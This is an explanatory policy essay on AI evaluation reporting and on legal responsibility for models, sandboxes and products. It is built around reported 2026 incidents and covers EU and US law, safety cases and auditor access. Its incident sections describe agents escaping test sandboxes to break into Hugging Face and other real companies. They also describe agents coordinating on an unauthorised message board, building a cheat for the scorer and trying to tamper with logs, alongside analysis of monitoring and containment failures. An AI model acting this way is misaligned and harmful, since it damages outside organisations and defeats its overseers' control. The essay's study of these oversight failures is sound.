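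Readers also need the number of test items and a record of any corrections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card doesn't say how many items its internal hallucination test has. TNW reports that Astra's published rate on this test changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later went back to 4.2%. Scores can change for innocent reasons as developers settle on a final version, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI suggests that developers say what changed whenever they revise a score.

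A report should also say who could approve or block it. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on Sol, and says it changed no conclusions as a result.

AISI's test of a simulated company network called Zero Energy comes close to a complete report. Here is how the seven items look in the account given by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

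| Item | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tools | A virtual machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and network access |
| Permissions | No login details for the company's network, and a single goal of taking administrative control of its research systems |
| Budget | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours |
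| Attempts | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time |
| Cost | A median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Safeguards | Switched off |

To interpret Sol's failures, a reader needs to know how many tokens a run was allowed to use, as well as how many the successful runs used, because a model that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more. To interpret "every completed run", a reader also needs the number of runs and the reasons any were incomplete.

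AISI reported that automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network, a step the test was supposed to include.

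## Law and responsibility for model, sandbox and product

The misconfigured router in AISI's test exposed only a simulated company, but in other security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real companies' systems. None of these tests involved a customer, so a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to any of them.

### Who supplied the model, the environment and the supervision

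In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI supplied both the models and the sandboxes they ran in, and some safeguards were switched off to measure the models' full ability. Other parties contributed some of the weak points. JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted, and Hugging Face's software both had previously unknown flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left access keys exposed on the internet.

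OpenAI's staff were also responsible for supervision, and they had several chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
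- **July 5:** After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package service. OpenAI takes it offline and closes the gaps it has found.
- **July 7 and 8:** The tests resume, and a day later agents are back on the internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face.
- **July 19:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly.

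Every part of the system contributed, so testing any one part alone would have missed much of the problem. During a training run that helped produce the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common, and training reinforced them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The sandboxes shared a package service that could reach the internet. The people who saw the June alert let the run continue.

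The other three developers say misconfigured tests caused their incidents. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three incidents involved Irregular, an independent testing firm.

| Developer | Model | Environment | Supervision | Outside organisations reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and one other service |
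| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | Irregular | Unclear | Three organisations |
| Google | A Gemini model | Test run with Irregular | Unclear | Three companies |
| Meta | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Test run by Irregular | Unclear | One company |

Supervision is hard to assign in the last three rows because both the developer and the testing firm could have watched for traffic to real addresses. Responsibility for the model's behaviour varies too. In one of Anthropic's cases, the test pointed Opus 4.7 at a fictional target whose name matched a real company's live domain, so the model was attacking what it had been told to attack. Google's model guessed credentials to get into real systems, though it was not supposed to be online. Meta stresses that its model did not escape from a sandbox, since the misconfiguration had already given it internet access.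 That moves some of the blame to Irregular, but the model still exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In a text reposted by beSpacific (2026), they write that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it.

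*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to pass, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

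The investigators could say much less about the people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the request to the period from July 7 to 13. The sighting in May and the alert on June 27 came before that period, and OpenAI's own detection came after it. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of these events, which is fairly candid. Still, a company that may be at fault should not decide which weeks an outside investigator examines.

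According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already made a broader request that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that a law could require this for severe incidents.

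### One model behind two tools

Suppose a developer sells the same model to two companies. One connects it to a calculator so that it can do sums for users. The other connects it to a code interpreter with network access so that it can pay users' bills. Lawmakers could regulate the model, each finished system, or the companies involved.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for looking beyond the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which can be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a harmful page. A model asked to write the email has no access to that page, so the only way to make it refuse phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. They conclude that defences belong mostly outside the model, in software such as email scanners, and that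 a safety question makes sense only in a specified context.

This fits the two products well, because a bad calculation can give Olivia a wrong total, while a bad program with network access can send her money to a stranger. The second company has to show that its approval step and network rules work, which it can't do by testing the model alone.

But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people misusing models. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection, and that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used. Nobody was misusing OpenAI's model in July. Its tendency to probe infrastructure came from training, and a product that another company built on the model would have had the same tendency.

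Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. Defenders of model-level rules point out that one model is used in many products and that its developer can test it before any of them exist. The calculator company probably has neither the skill nor the access to find out whether the model can break into computers. If the developer tests this once, both customers benefit. A change of settings can also turn the calculator into a network agent without changing the model, so it helps to know in advance what the model could then do.

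*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls these two kinds of work upstream and downstream. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Safety work on frontier models, the most capable ones, is mostly upstream and deals with abilities that matter across many uses, such as evading human control. The bill-paying agent needs upstream tests of whether the model can and will attack other systems, and downstream tests of whether this product pays the right people.

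A third approach regulates how the developer, as a company, trains and tests models, who answers alerts, and when it must report an incident. These rules can apply before there is a product, so they fit the July breach best. The on-call decision of June 27 was not a property of a model, and no customer had a system to assess. The approach works less well for the two products because lawmakers usually limit it to the largest developers. It may not cover a small company that buys a model and gives it an unrestricted network connection.

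### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates models and systems separately. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The harness and code interpreter are presumably such components too, though the recital doesn't mention them.

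The duties for a system depend mostly on its purpose, and much less on what its code can access. A system that assesses whether people are creditworthy is high-risk, even if it only runs calculations in a sandbox with no network. An agent that pays Olivia's bills over the internet is not high-risk merely because it has network access. The rules for systems therefore don't separate the calculator from the network tool in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

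Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce risks from its development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2025.

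Article 55 doesn't specify which tools a model should have during testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the model rules, fills much of this gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to test models with software and tools equivalent to those they expect the models to be used with, as far as they know what those are. Text-only testing would not be enough for a model that customers will connect to a network. This commitment is probably the most important one in the Code for program-aided models, because the choice of harness alone can move a score by tens of points.

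Other articles deal with the supply chain. A model's developer must provide documentation of the model's abilities and limits, including how it interacts with outside software, to companies that build on it. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a bank that used the calculator product to decide who gets a loan would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

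OpenAI and Anthropic often make both the model and the product. Article 75 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the AI Office supervise both when the same provider developed them. One regulator can then compare the model's test results with the product's permissions. When a different company builds the product, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the product, so both could overlook a fault in how the model and product interact.

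Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. For now, the Act's rules for models are stronger than its rules for systems. The Commission originally proposed that the amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider made the underlying model.

The Act mostly doesn't cover internal testing, because it excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still used only for research. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that drove the July breach, so that model was probably outside the Act, although it caused real damage to a company with a European presence.

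### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered in California.

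California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must explicitly cover the risks of using a model internally and the possibility that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. California's law covers much more of what happens inside a developer than the EU's definition does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

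It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the July breach as a critical safety incident. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars that the law treats as catastrophic. But the law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In ExploitGym, a model is supposed to attack the software in the task, not OpenAI's own infrastructure, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. This uncertainty is a weakness in a rule meant to produce quick reports.

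New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Neither law has a special test for tools. A large developer has to consider what its model could do with network access, but a small company that adds that access has no duties under either law.

An Illinois law regulates employers that use AI rather than its developers. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if it uses AI in hiring or promotion in a way that discriminates against a protected group. This applies regardless of who trained the model or how large it is.

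| Law | Attaches to | Reaches internal testing? | Calculator or network tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Provider of a model | Mostly not before release | Code asks for tests with expected tools |
| EU AI Act, system rules | A system and its purpose | Mostly not before release | Matters less than purpose |
| California | Large developer | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Developer must consider serious risks from either |
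| Illinois employment law | An employer's use | No | Matters only if it affects discrimination |

US federal work on agents consists mainly of voluntary standards. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for information on securing agents against risks that arise from combining a model with the software around it. In February it started an initiative on standards for agents. Such standards could be useful to the company building the bill-paying agent.

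OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and says that OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. The national rules would apply to the model behind both of Olivia's products, but they would still need a way to count abilities that the model has only when connected to a tool.

### An argument for continuing a training run

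A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long written them for hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments about deploying a system in a given context, so the argument should cover a sandbox or a network connection from the start.

On September 28, OpenAI proposed writing them for an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The proposal covers three kinds of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to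 make training AI models safer* describes:

1. **Alignment training.** Developers remove faulty tasks, adjust the scoring so that cheating doesn't earn reward, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test.
2. **Containment.** They secure the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, and have models attack both to find gaps. They also keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit.
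3. **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run.

These protections depend on one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tries to escape in one run out of 10, that a sandbox fails against one attempt in 20, and that monitoring misses one escape in five. If the failures were independent, only one run in 1,000 would end in an undetected escape. The failures at OpenAI weren't independent. The research model trained during the weeks when the sandboxes leaked, and its agents had practice with message boards and internet access before the breach. The containment failure in May probably made the alignment failure in July more likely. A safety case therefore has to cover the combined system, because separate claims about each protection would leave out this dependence.

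The proposal also requires people to review the safety case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, and each can veto the run. If a newly discovered flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

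Some of these measures would have helped in July, but the automatic pause, one of the main safeguards, might not have. It applies when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. On June 27, people responded to the alert and decided the run could continue. The rule about new flaws would have been more useful, because by then agents had already found a route to the internet that the sandbox was supposed to block.

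The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The first message board came from training runs, but the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly closes this gap. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. This is close to the standard the two products for Olivia would need.

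### What an outsider can check

An outside auditor can test some claims in a safety case directly:

| Claim | Possible check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward cheating | Read a sample of highly rewarded sessions | Rare or well-hidden cheating |
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Inspect its rules and have a strong model attack it | Flaws that nobody has found |
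| Staff stop a dangerous run in time | Trigger an alert without warning and time the response | How staff would judge an ambiguous alert |
| The records are complete | Compare agents' logs with separate network logs | Activity that neither log captured |

The third check, which tests a company's practice more than its technology, would have been the most relevant to June 27. OpenAI's guidelines say that auditors should have enough access to verify the contents of a safety case. Its November 16 agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) show what this access means in practice so far.

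thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. METR can examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including versions of the model saved during training, the agents' sessions and the monitoring records. Within that run it sets its own priorities. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect it if they did. Transluce will review the quality of the alignment tests themselves, while Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

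This is real access to models and data, and with it METR could find a training problem that OpenAI had missed. But the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can speak only to some employees. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired object that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things.

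Under these terms, an auditor could learn whether a monitor detects agents talking to each other. The auditor would have more trouble learning why someone who received the alert let the run continue, which mattered at least as much in July.

### When a new tool calls for a new test

OpenAI let agents install packages so that they could use ordinary software, and this seemingly minor permission became their main way to reach the internet. Changing a system's permissions can therefore matter more than changing its model.

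Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer updates its report on a model when giving the model new tools, or building it into products in a new way, materially undermines the earlier conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the same commitment by OpenAI, along with a review, at least every six months, of whether to update the reports on its most capable models. California requires a new public report for a new or substantially modified model, but connecting an unchanged model to a network would not obviously count as a substantial modification.

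A workable test is whether the change lets the system reach or do something that the last assessment assumed it could not. For Olivia's two products, that would give results like these:

| Change | What needs testing again |
|---|---|
| The calculator accepts longer numbers | Accuracy on those numbers |
| Code can download packages | Every route from the sandbox to the network |
| An agent that can send messages may now read private files | Both permissions together, including prompt injection |
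| Payments no longer need Olivia's approval | Wrong payments and prompt injection |
| A stronger model runs in the same sandbox | Whether the sandbox still contains it |

The third row is easy to overlook because a developer may have tested each permission separately and found it harmless. In the last row, a new model runs in an unchanged sandbox, whose earlier test results came from a model that may have been worse at escaping.

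The obvious objection to testing every combination of permissions is cost. Each extra permission doubles the number of combinations, as each extra tool does, and developers change their products all the time. Even a large company could not test every combination after every update, and trying to do so would bankrupt a small one.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing the widest set of permissions they intend to allow, with the fewest safeguards. Narrower settings then need only a quick check that the limits work. Similarly, under EU law, a change to a high-risk system doesn't normally count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in its original assessment. The small company behind the calculator would pay very little under this approach and would need a full assessment only if it wanted to add the network connection.

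Pausing a model's development is a greater burden. In August, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its protections, and had kept its largest planned run on hold. A company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the burden of a later pause, in September, as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build models beyond agreed thresholds.

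One of the measures OpenAI proposes for these thresholds is perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help regulators compare models from different companies. But it measures only the model, so it would not change if a developer replaced the calculator with a network connection. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and those would have to cover the tools.
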